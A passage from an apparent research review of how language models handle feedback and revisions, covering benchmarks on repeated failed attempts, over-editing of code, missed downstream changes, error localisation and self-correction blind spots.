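In programming, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the instructions mistakenly left out the name of a function that the tests called. The feedback showed the name, any_account_below_zero, in the failed test. Qwen submitted the same code three times. Its fourth response described the mismatch as a copy-paste error in the problem but kept the old name, and its fifth attempt was the same as its first. Sonnet 4.6 received the same kind of feedback, changed the name and passed on its second attempt.

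This case separates finding a fault from fixing it. The feedback supplied the one word Qwen's program needed, and by the fourth attempt Qwen had explained the problem correctly. Its failure to fix the program is therefore hard to blame on the program's logic, the difficulty of the task, or poor feedback.

### Repairs that break something else

Many revisions that met every request still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had satisfied. This happened mostly in AdvancedIF and the specialist-knowledge tasks, where an answer has to meet many requirements.

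In one of these tasks, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. It failed four on its first attempt, then three, two and one on the next three. On its fifth, it fixed the last fault, a damaging generalisation about a group of people, but it also offered to rewrite material that it should have passed on as too serious to fix. It therefore failed a requirement it had met on the fourth attempt. Someone checking only the latest complaint would have thought the fifth attempt had succeeded. Opus 4.7 also fixed one fault and introduced another before it succeeded on its fourth attempt.

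The programmer whose chatbot reintroduced bug A while fixing bug C had the same problem. These failures differ from an ordinary minimal correction because the model acts on the complaint and may change a lot. In both cases, though, the model focuses on the named fault at the expense of the rest of the answer.

### What the feedback has to contain

For the specialist-knowledge tasks, Yen and colleagues also took the requirements that a model failed on its first attempt and counted how many it met in its best attempt. They pooled the results of five models, each given 30 tasks.

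| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

More than a third of the faults disappeared by chance when the models tried again without feedback and the best result was kept. Binary feedback and critiques written without the rubric did no better. Only critiques by a model that knew the requirements helped, and they doubled the rate. In these tasks, the models mostly lacked information about the grader's requirements. A model can't infer a requirement that nobody has mentioned and that doesn't follow from the task, so a poor revision after a vague complaint may be weak evidence of how deeply the model reasons.

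Programming problem statements contain more of the information needed for a correct answer, and binary feedback was enough to help one model. Sonnet 4.6 scored 62% on one set of problems and 81% on another over five attempts when it was told only that its code had failed hidden tests, compared with 36% and 64% when the attempts were independent. The same feedback changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. The researchers attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out why its code failed, which tests of error finding measure more directly. Some of the gain might also come from seeing which solution had failed and trying a different one.

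The model's success also depends on how much of the conversation it can read. Replacing its earlier attempts with a summary lowered the success rate by 14.4 points on medical advice, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on specialist knowledge. The rate changed by less than two points on AdvancedIF and programming. Evidently the earlier attempts contain details that the model needs for a good revision, even if they also mislead it.

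### Studies with higher success rates

Models look much more responsive in other experiments. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 complaints from ShareLM, a public collection of real conversations. They asked models to revise the criticised answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it was shown them and 70% when it wasn't. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, resolved 53% with the complaints and 26% without them.

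The complaint therefore added 19 points to Gemini's score, and the other 70 came from self-correction without feedback. In both cases the researchers asked the model to improve the answer, which hints that something is wrong with it. They had also removed complaints that reflected one user's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left just under half of the original set. The remaining complaints were about faults that would matter to anyone asking the same question, and a capable model can often notice such faults without feedback.

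Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. They swapped a cause with its effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced one name with another or reversed a condition. Then they varied how much they told the model.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
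| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model gained far more from each extra piece of information. But the planted errors are small because the researchers asked for minimal changes to correct answers. If a planted error puts the wrong software library in one line, changing that line fixes the answer. A model that only ever changed the criticised detail would score well, so the results can't show whether models deal with errors that have a wider source.

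*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 models on longer and more varied work, with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 checks the answer against the list, and the model receives every failed item reworded as an instruction. For example, "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…".

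With this feedback, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% on its first answer to 98.4% on its fifth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 29.5% to 94.7%. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 30.1%. When the models had to revise without feedback, none scored above 31.3%.

GPT-5 reached only 79.0% with guidance, although its first answers were among the best. The scores for individual requirements suggest a cause other than resistance to correction. Its fifth answers met 81.1% of all requirements on average, so the failed answers met only about a tenth of theirs, compared with about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed answers. An answer that ignored one or two instructions would have met most of its requirements. The experiment capped the length of each reply, so GPT-5 may have run out of space while reasoning and returned little or nothing.

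The near-perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because the checklist can reveal the answer. In a biology problem about mimicry, one item states that the correct choices are 1, 4 and 8. A model that receives this as an instruction only has to copy it, which the filter in *Feedback Friction* was meant to prevent.

In a variation on the experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist, which is closer to ordinary conversation, where users rarely list every fault. The models fixed the faults that the feedback named and struggled with the rest. The researchers had designed the checklist items to overlap as little as possible, so one fault gave the models little indication of another. A missing citation in an essay, for example, doesn't suggest that an argument three paragraphs later is weak. The result therefore resembles minimal correction on a large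 scale but differs from the example of the three prices, where one mistaken rule made all three figures wrong and correcting the first gave the chatbot a reason to revisit the others.

The models did much better when they could read the whole checklist, even without being told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then passed 75.8% of the problems by its fifth answer instead of 31.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2% instead of 4.6%. They could fix many of their errors once they knew the criteria, as the models in the specialist-knowledge tasks could when the critic had the rubric.

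Lee and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to keep improving its answers without feedback, and found signs that its reasoning became shallower. Its written working shrank by about 70% after the first answer. At first it often stopped to reconsider or try another approach, but later it mostly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent. Perhaps it would have checked its answer more thoroughly if someone had told it that the answer was wrong.

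### Why the rates differ so much

Each of the four experiments asked something different of the model.

| Experiment | Attempts | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feedback Friction* | Up to 10 | The right final answer | Scores level off below the target |
| Yen and colleagues | Usually up to 5 | Every request met, for the count of revisions | 44% of revisions |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | One revision | The complaint resolved | 89% and 53% of real complaints |
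| Lee and colleagues | Up to 5 | Every item on the checklist | Up to 98.4% of problems |

Part of the difference comes from how hard the task still is once the model has the feedback. A model told which step of its AIME solution is wrong still has to finish a hard problem, and the filter hides the result. Adding an item from a checklist to an essay is often easier. The real complaints were mostly easier still for Gemini, which resolved 70% of them without reading them.

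A model that gets feedback only after failing also faces a harder mix of problems in each round. Suppose a model has 100 faults to fix, and each attempt has a 90% chance of fixing each of the 80 easy ones but only a 20% chance of fixing each of the 20 hard ones. The first revision fixes 76 faults. Of the 24 that remain, 16 are hard, so the second revision fixes only about 43% of them, and the third fixes about 24% of what is left. The scores level off even though the model responds to feedback as well as before. A plateau by itself is therefore weak evidence of resistance, and the repeated multiple-choice answers are stronger evidence.

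The 842 revisions come from tasks that the model failed at first, and they overrepresent the tasks that it struggled to fix. A task that it fixes on the first try after feedback contributes one revision, while a task that it never fixes usually contributes four. The finding that 22% of revisions met no request therefore doesn't mean that models ignore 22% of complaints. The 89% for real complaints doesn't have this bias, because each complaint counts once.

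Strict grading can also make a responsive model look bad. If an answer has ten requirements and the model has a 95% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked mainly whether the revision had dealt with the complaint. Their AI judge agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). On the real complaints kappa was only 0.24, so the figures of 89% and 70% are much less certain than those for planted errors.

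An AI judge often failed to pick the corrected answer when asked more vaguely which of two revisions was better. The test covered 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed with feedback and left in place without it. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of these cases. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the judge seems to have favoured these changes over the correction. A developer who used such a judge to score answers in training would often reward the answer that still contained the error.

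## Whether a revision reaches everything it should, and nothing else

A revision can make the change the user asked for but fail to update other parts of the answer that depend on it, or needlessly change parts that were sound. Researchers can count both errors if they know in advance which parts should change.

### Following a change through a plan

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) introduces RevPropBench, a test of whether models miss the consequences of a revision. In each item, a user and a chatbot have spent several turns putting together a document such as a travel plan, an invoice or a project schedule. The document is in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. The user then asks to change one value, and the model has to list every change the document now needs.

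In one item, the user plans a trip that begins on May 14 and gives the other dates relative to that date. The flight out is two days after the start, the hotel check-in three days after, and the flight home eight days after. A dinner, a food tour, a museum visit and the hotel checkout fall in between. The user wants a reminder to call the hotel one day before check-in. Then the user writes, "Please change the trip to begin on May 17, 2026."

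The right revision moves nine dates by three days and leaves the reminder's text unchanged. If the model changes only the start date, the flight out stays on May 16, a day before the trip begins. The reminder's date is the easiest to overlook because it depends on the check-in date, which depends on the start date. The finished plan alone doesn't show that all nine dates should move, since a traveller might have fixed some of them for other reasons, but the conversation does.

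GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations from 50 scenarios, each in three sizes of about 10, 50 and 100 values. The scenarios cover several ways a change can spread. For example, a new quantity on an invoice changes the subtotal and the charges based on it, while a larger volume of data may cross a threshold that switches a storage policy. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the correct changes for all 150 items. A human annotator then spent more than 32 hours checking them and revised 23 items. The annotator could mark a value as optional if it could reasonably either change or stay the same.

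Kikuta reports results on 120 of the items. A model completes an item only if its final document matches the correct one exactly. The scoring also separates omitted changes, needless changes and changes to the wrong value.

Six models completed between 68.3% and 93.0% of the items when given both the conversation and the current document. GPT-5.4 mini did best, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Qwen3.5-122B completed 90.3% with both sources but only 81.7% with the document alone, so the conversation contained information it needed. Most errors were omissions.

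These scores probably overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the instructions told them to follow every chain of dependencies to its end, which few users would think to write. The user in these items has also changed their mind rather than found a mistake, so the model doesn't have to diagnose an error. The omissions therefore show that models can fail to carry a change through even when the reason for it is plain.

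### What extra computation buys

Kikuta also tested whether models do better with more computation per answer. Each method in the table uses five calls to the model, and the last column compares it with a single call.

| Method | Change in completion rate |
|---|---|
| The model reviews and corrects its own changes four times | +0.5 to +8.2% |
| Five answers; keep only the changes that all five contain | −13.2 to −21.3% |
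| Five answers; keep the changes that most, or any, of them contain | −0.8 to +4.8% |
| Five answers; choose the one most similar to the others | +1.8 to +7.7% |
| Four answers; the model chooses the best | +3.3 to +12.5% |

A model improved less by reviewing its own work than by choosing between separate answers. The review prompt may be part of the reason, because it included an instruction to treat the model's changes as correct by default. Generating three answers in parallel and choosing between them raised the completion rate by 2.2 to 9.7%, and performance had largely levelled off by four or five model calls.

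The rule that all five answers must agree did badly because it discards a correct change if even one answer omits it. But it lowered completion less than it would have if the omissions had been random. If attempts were independent, a model that completes 68.3% of items would get all five answers right about 15% of the time (0.683⁵ ≈ 0.15), but even the largest drop in the table would leave it completing at least 47%. Models evidently fail some items nearly every time, and sampling more answers can't help much with those.

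### Sentences that depend on a number

The consequences of a change are harder to find in prose, where a sentence can depend on a fact without repeating it. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests models on 122 factual changes to artificial research papers. In one, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. The model has to replace the number wherever it appears, change "medium-scale" to "small-scale", and revise both a sentence that calls the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" and another that mentions "a few hundred items".

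The models almost always updated sentences that repeated the number or used the standard label. On 461 harder cases with looser wording, five models scored from 14.8% to 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and would have scored 74.4% if sentences it rightly removed had counted as correct. In most of its outright failures, it had left the sentence unchanged.

This kind of minimal correction could easily occur in real work. Kruthof had a model search 199 recent papers about datasets and language-model tests for descriptions that depend on a number, and it found them in 37% of the papers. An author who asks a chatbot to update a number may get back a paper with contradictions that a search for the old number would miss.

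### Repairs that change too much

In programming, models often make the opposite error and change too much. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions with known correct versions and introduced small errors, such as replacing < with <= or ending a range one step late. They put one error in 232 of the functions and two in the other 168, and kept a broken function only if it failed its tests.

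Because the researchers did the damage themselves, they know the smallest right repair, which is to undo it. Half of these repairs change a single token (a word, name or symbol in the code), and none touches more than two lines. If C is the broken function, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the measure of over-editing is

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here d is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer function, not by the combined length as in the edit distance ratio. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. A model that fixes it and also replaces 30 others has an excess of 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. The researchers calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model couldn't score well by doing nothing. They also measured how much branching and nesting each repair added.

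The excess agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and in about 95% of the pairs on which they reached a verdict, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review. But a high excess doesn't always mean the changes were needless. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear.

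One function had an off-by-one boundary error, and the right repair changed one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks, data type conversions and code to handle missing values. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Among the models that reliably solved this problem, the typical repair added from 2 to 60 lines, depending on the model.

The next table gives results for some of the models with extended reasoning. The ordinary request was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other request added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

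| Model | Passed | Excess | Passed, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
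| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

The Claude models changed little and passed most often, but GPT-5.5 passed more often than DeepSeek V3.2 while changing slightly more. Neither extended reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced the excess changes. The ordinary request was to "complete" a function that was already complete, which may have encouraged additions.

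The extra clause reduced the excess in all 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tested. The average fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. Much of the over-editing is therefore a default that a user can change with a few words.

Over-editing can also do harm that the tests don't catch. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs that changed much more than needed. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again in a different way, and 35% changed what the function returned or did. In one, GPT-5.5 repaired a program that logs processor use but also replaced its one-record-per-line output with a single list at the end, so another program that reads the log line by line could fail. Yen and colleagues saw similar damage when revisions broke requirements that earlier attempts had met.

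Models over-edit prose too. In a task where the model should correct only clear errors, *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes the extra changes to the models' tendency to write more fluent text.

### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs. They compared four methods on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. Supervised fine-tuning used the known smallest repairs as examples. A variant used the model's own smallest working repairs. Direct preference optimisation trained the model to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest. In reinforcement learning, a repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed one scored −0.2.

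| Method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score (32.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

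Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo the particular kinds of damage it had seen. Its excess on new bugs was tiny, but that measure covers only the minority of those bugs it still repaired. Reinforcement learning transferred best to new bugs, with small edits and no loss of general coding ability. It also reduced the excess on real bugs in another programming language, Java, from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model repaired only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

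The reward had to include the size of the edit, because training a model only to pass tests doesn't penalise changes to sound code. When the reward counted only whether the repair passed, the excess on new bugs was 0.189. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues) also uses a reward that favours small, correct edits.

### Whether chatbots are simply conservative

Chatbots often change far too much code but leave outdated sentences untouched, so they aren't simply reluctant to change their answers. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because Claude Opus 4.7 left about a quarter of the difficult sentences in Kruthof's papers uncorrected and also made some needless changes to code, though fewer than most models.

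Models may judge each passage by how good it looks on its own. "Neither tiny nor sprawling" reads well, so it stays. A function that doesn't check its input looks weak, so the model adds checks. The model hasn't worked out what the correction requires in either case. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but it would account for both errors without assuming that the model prefers small edits or large ones.

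Who wrote the text may also matter. In *CROCODIL* (2026), models modified functions in the programming language Rust. In 14 of 16 pairings, a model made more changes to another model's code than to its own, by up to 14%. The model hadn't written the functions in the over-editing test either, so a chatbot revising its own answer might change somewhat less than in that test.

Some studies measure both omissions and needless changes on the same models. Kikuta counts both in RevPropBench, but gives the breakdown for all six models together. Kruthof defines a measure of damage to unrelated sentences but doesn't report it for each model. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. They put several separate bugs into correct programs and asked models to fix them with as few changes as possible.

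Their "precision" is the share of a model's edited lines that were needed for the repair, with a small allowance for slightly longer fixes. Their "recall" is the share of bugs the model fixed. To judge one bug at a time, they combine the model's edit for that bug with the known repairs for all the others, then run the tests. The figures below are for their harder set, where a bug can cover several lines.

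| Model | Programs that passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 45.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

Models that made fewer needless changes generally also fixed more of the bugs. If models differed mainly in how cautious they were, we would expect the reverse. But the recall figures understate how many bugs models fix when they rewrite a lot. GPT-5.1-Codex has a pass rate above its recall, which shouldn't happen because a program passes only if all its bugs are gone. It happens because the scoring can't always match a heavily rewritten passage to the bug that used to be there.

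### How a rewrite can miss the cause

Suppose a function should average the last three temperature readings but averages only the last two. A model told that the output is wrong might rewrite most of the function, renaming variables, adding a check for an empty list and converting text to numbers, but still copy over the code that selects only two readings, leaving the error in place.

Chai and colleagues inspected repairs that failed the tests even though some of the edits were right. In 29% of them, the model missed at least one bug and also made unnecessary or harmful changes. In another 31%, it missed bugs without changing anything else, which is closer to an ordinary minimal correction. In the remaining 39%, it fixed every original bug but introduced a new one.

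A large rewrite can also succeed without a diagnosis. If the model writes the temperature function again from its description, the new version may select three readings without the model identifying that the old one selected two. When Chai and colleagues gave models up to three more attempts, or showed them the test results, more programs passed but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. The coding agent Claude Code had a precision of only about 50%.

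### When a request for small edits could do harm

Asking for small edits helped in both programming studies. When Chai and colleagues removed that instruction, every model's precision and recall fell. Recall may have fallen partly because rewritten code is hard to match to bugs, but that difficulty doesn't affect the higher pass rates in the 400-function test. So for these bugs, users can ask for a small repair without making a correct one less likely.

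But these researchers chose bugs with local repairs and kept them separate, so fixing one never required a change elsewhere. When an error affects much of an answer, the correct revision is large, and a request to preserve the original could discourage necessary changes. In the example of the three prices, "keep as much as possible" favours 96, 200 and 50 over 96, 192 and 48.

None of these studies tests that request on answers with widespread consequences, but two of their results suggest a risk. In RevPropBench, when five answers had to agree on a change, the errors were almost all omissions, while accepting a change from any one of them introduced many needless changes. With the same set of answers, then, a stricter rule reduced needless changes but increased omissions. Choosing better between whole answers improved the overall result, so this tradeoff isn't fixed, but we should expect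 it from an instruction that only makes a model more reluctant to change things.

Kruthof's results also suggest that caution can make a model miss consequences it is able to find. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a short plan before editing, its score on the difficult sentences fell from 70.5% to 55.5%. Among the sentences with the most open-ended wording, it failed to correctly update 39% of those it had updated correctly without a plan. The plan may have made the model too conservative, but it may also have listed the wrong sentences or taken up space in the context.

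The wording of the request may affect the result. Zhu and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen3-14B. Limiting the model to three changed lines gave the smallest excess, 0.024, and a pass rate of 79.3%. Telling it to find the bug before fixing it gave a slightly larger excess, 0.050, and the highest pass rate, 81.3%. These differences are small, and the bugs were again local. On the trip plan, a three-line limit would rule out the correct answer, because nine dates have to move.

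## Whether models can find the source of an error

Chatbots might make minimal corrections because they can't find where an error began. A model that can't trace an error to its source has no reliable way to decide how much of its answer to change, so it may correct only the detail the user named and leave the earlier mistake that caused it. Researchers have tested whether models can locate errors by showing them a piece of reasoning that contains a known mistake and asking them where it is.

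### Locating a mistake and repairing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 puzzle solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote one step at a time. The puzzles need no expert knowledge. They involve sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, doing arithmetic in several steps, or closing a string of brackets in the right order (a task known as Dyck languages). At least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution to the first four kinds of puzzle, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

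In one solution, the model sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It gets the order right but leaves out "hypochlorite" when it joins the parts in its fourth step. The word reappears in the final answer, which is correct, so only someone who reads the steps would notice the mistake.

Five models were asked to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but it was right only 52.9% of the time when asked about each step separately, and 39.8% when it read the whole solution and named a step. Asking for more checks also caused more false alarms. If each check independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a correct 12-step solution will get at least one about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46).

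Tyen and colleagues tested repair separately, with a method they call backtracking. Software deletes the first wrong step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 rewrites that step at a higher temperature, in up to eight versions. If they all match the deleted step, the old step stays. The model continues from there to a new answer. For comparison, the researchers also cut solutions at a random step.

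| Task | Wrong answers fixed, cut at the mistake | Wrong answers fixed, cut at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Dyck languages | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Models were 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely to repair a wrong answer when they were told where the mistake was. The researchers concluded that models of the time could correct reasoning errors and that the main obstacle was finding them. That seems right in relative terms, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the models were told exactly where to restart.

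Backtracking is also easier for the model than answering a complaint, because the software removes the mistake and the model never has to read or explain it. A chatbot told that its first price should be 96, however, still has its whole faulty answer in its context. PaLM 2's successes show that it could take a better step from a sound starting point, which is easier than understanding why the old step was wrong.

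### Newer models on the same task

These results are for models from 2023, and reasoning models do much better. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested several reasoning models on BIG-Bench Mistake in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table shows how often some of the models found the first mistake.

| Model | Dyck languages | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
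|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, without extended working | 15.2% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended working | 38.1% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 50.7% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's o3 averages 84% over the five tasks. In simulations by Tyen and colleagues, 60 to 70% was enough for backtracking to fix more answers than it spoiled on most tasks, and o3's average is well above that. The table doesn't include any of the newest models.

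The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the progress on some tasks because its row comes from the simplest prompting method. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, it scored 90.7% on shuffled objects, almost as high as o3. The two versions of Qwen3-30B make a fairer comparison because they are the same size. Extended reasoning helped greatly with brackets, clues and word sorting, but hardly at all with arithmetic and shuffled objects.

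Diagnosing an error takes more than naming the step where it occurs. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) separately tests whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the same error as a human expert. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata also tested whether reasoning models recover from errors in the middle of their own work. They took correct working from nine open models, cut it off at five different points, and changed the last step before the cut. Sometimes they added a false step or an invented fact, such as a made-up rule for multiplying a two-digit number by nine. The same model then continued from the altered text eight times. In most cases, the majority of these continuations still reached the right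 answer on nearly all the problems, although early changes did more damage and smaller models recovered less often.

Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", played a large part in the recoveries. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the working without changing its content, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. This suggests that a model's writing style affects whether it rechecks its work. But the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model that detected something odd could return to a method that had already worked. A model may have no such method when the error comes from its own mistaken belief.

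### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui tests whether a model that can recognise an error will look for it in its own answer. Tsui puts the same false answer in either the user's message or the model's reply. In the external version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the internal version, the user only asks the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the error in the external version but ends its reply without correcting it in the internal one.

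The test uses three sets of errors: 286 trivial ones like this, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with genuine errors by language models. Its main measure, the blind spot, compares a model's accuracy in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors ÷ accuracy on external errors)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error is its own rather than external. If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of the external cases and 28.4% of the internal ones, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80 = 64.5%. This is not the share of its own errors that it fails to correct. The 14 open models without extended reasoning that Tsui tested also had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had smaller blind spots, of 41.4% and 52.5%.

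Adding the word "Wait" after the internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With extended reasoning off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with extended reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so these models could already find it and only needed something to make them look. However, every answer in the test starts out wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

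Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in sets of example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. The typical example in ordinary sets has none, because people write and prefer polished answers without false starts. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example has 30 and 170 of these words, respectively. A model trained only on polished answers gets few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

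To test the explanation, he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The test was about mathematics but more than 98% of the examples were not, so the model had probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than more mathematics. Reasoning models, which are trained on many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

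Tsui also examined activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text, in two small models. He measured how they differed on average between internal and external errors. When he shifted the activations for an internal error towards the pattern for an external one, the models corrected themselves more often. A random shift of the same size mostly had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to prompt correction through a different mechanism.

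There is good evidence that a model can miss an error it is able to recognise. It is less clear how much this explains in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. Tsui also showed models errors that they had made naturally and failed to correct, presenting them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these, which is a minimum for the share they could have caught in their own answers. The rest are ambiguous, but many may come from something the model doesn't know, in which case prompting it to look again wouldn't help.

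The internal version also contains no complaint. A user's objection may prompt the model to search for errors, as "Wait" does. If so, the blind spot would better explain why an error survives until someone complains than why the correction is too small. But a complaint may prompt a search only in the part of the answer it mentions. After the remark about 96, the chatbot might leave the other two prices unchecked because they are still its own work and nobody has questioned them. No experiment here tests this, though it would fit the finding that models given half of a checklist fixed the faults it named and struggled with the others.

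### How often reflection changes an answer

Reasoning models often write "wait" as they work, but they may not change their answers when they do. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of these models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 solutions from each model. Another model marked each place where a solution reached a possible answer, and the study counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

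In more than 90% of the reflections, the models kept their earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text written after the first answer made up 17 to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because a good checker should confirm right answers. If 80 of 100 first answers are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 80 of them. How often the model corrects wrong answers matters more here. We can estimate this for Qwen3-8B, which was 80.9% accurate when the researchers stopped it at its first answer and 84.7% accurate when they let it continue. Continuing therefore reduced the number of wrong answers per 100 from about 19 to about 15. This net reduction of roughly a fifth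 isn't negligible, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on solutions with different numbers of reflections. Training on solutions with six reflections instead of one raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. They then varied how many of the training solutions contained a successful correction, from none to all, but this made no consistent difference. In every case, after a wrong answer, the next answer was right only about 4 to 6% of the time.

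This seems to contradict Tsui's training experiment, in which examples of correction helped a great deal. The kind of error probably explains the difference. Tsui planted errors that the model could often recognise, so rechecking was enough. Kang and colleagues let the models make their own errors, and a model that has just made a mistake will often accept the same reasoning when it rechecks. Their low correction rate is close to the 4.3 to 10.8% that models caught when Tsui showed them their natural errors, although the two experiments measured different things.

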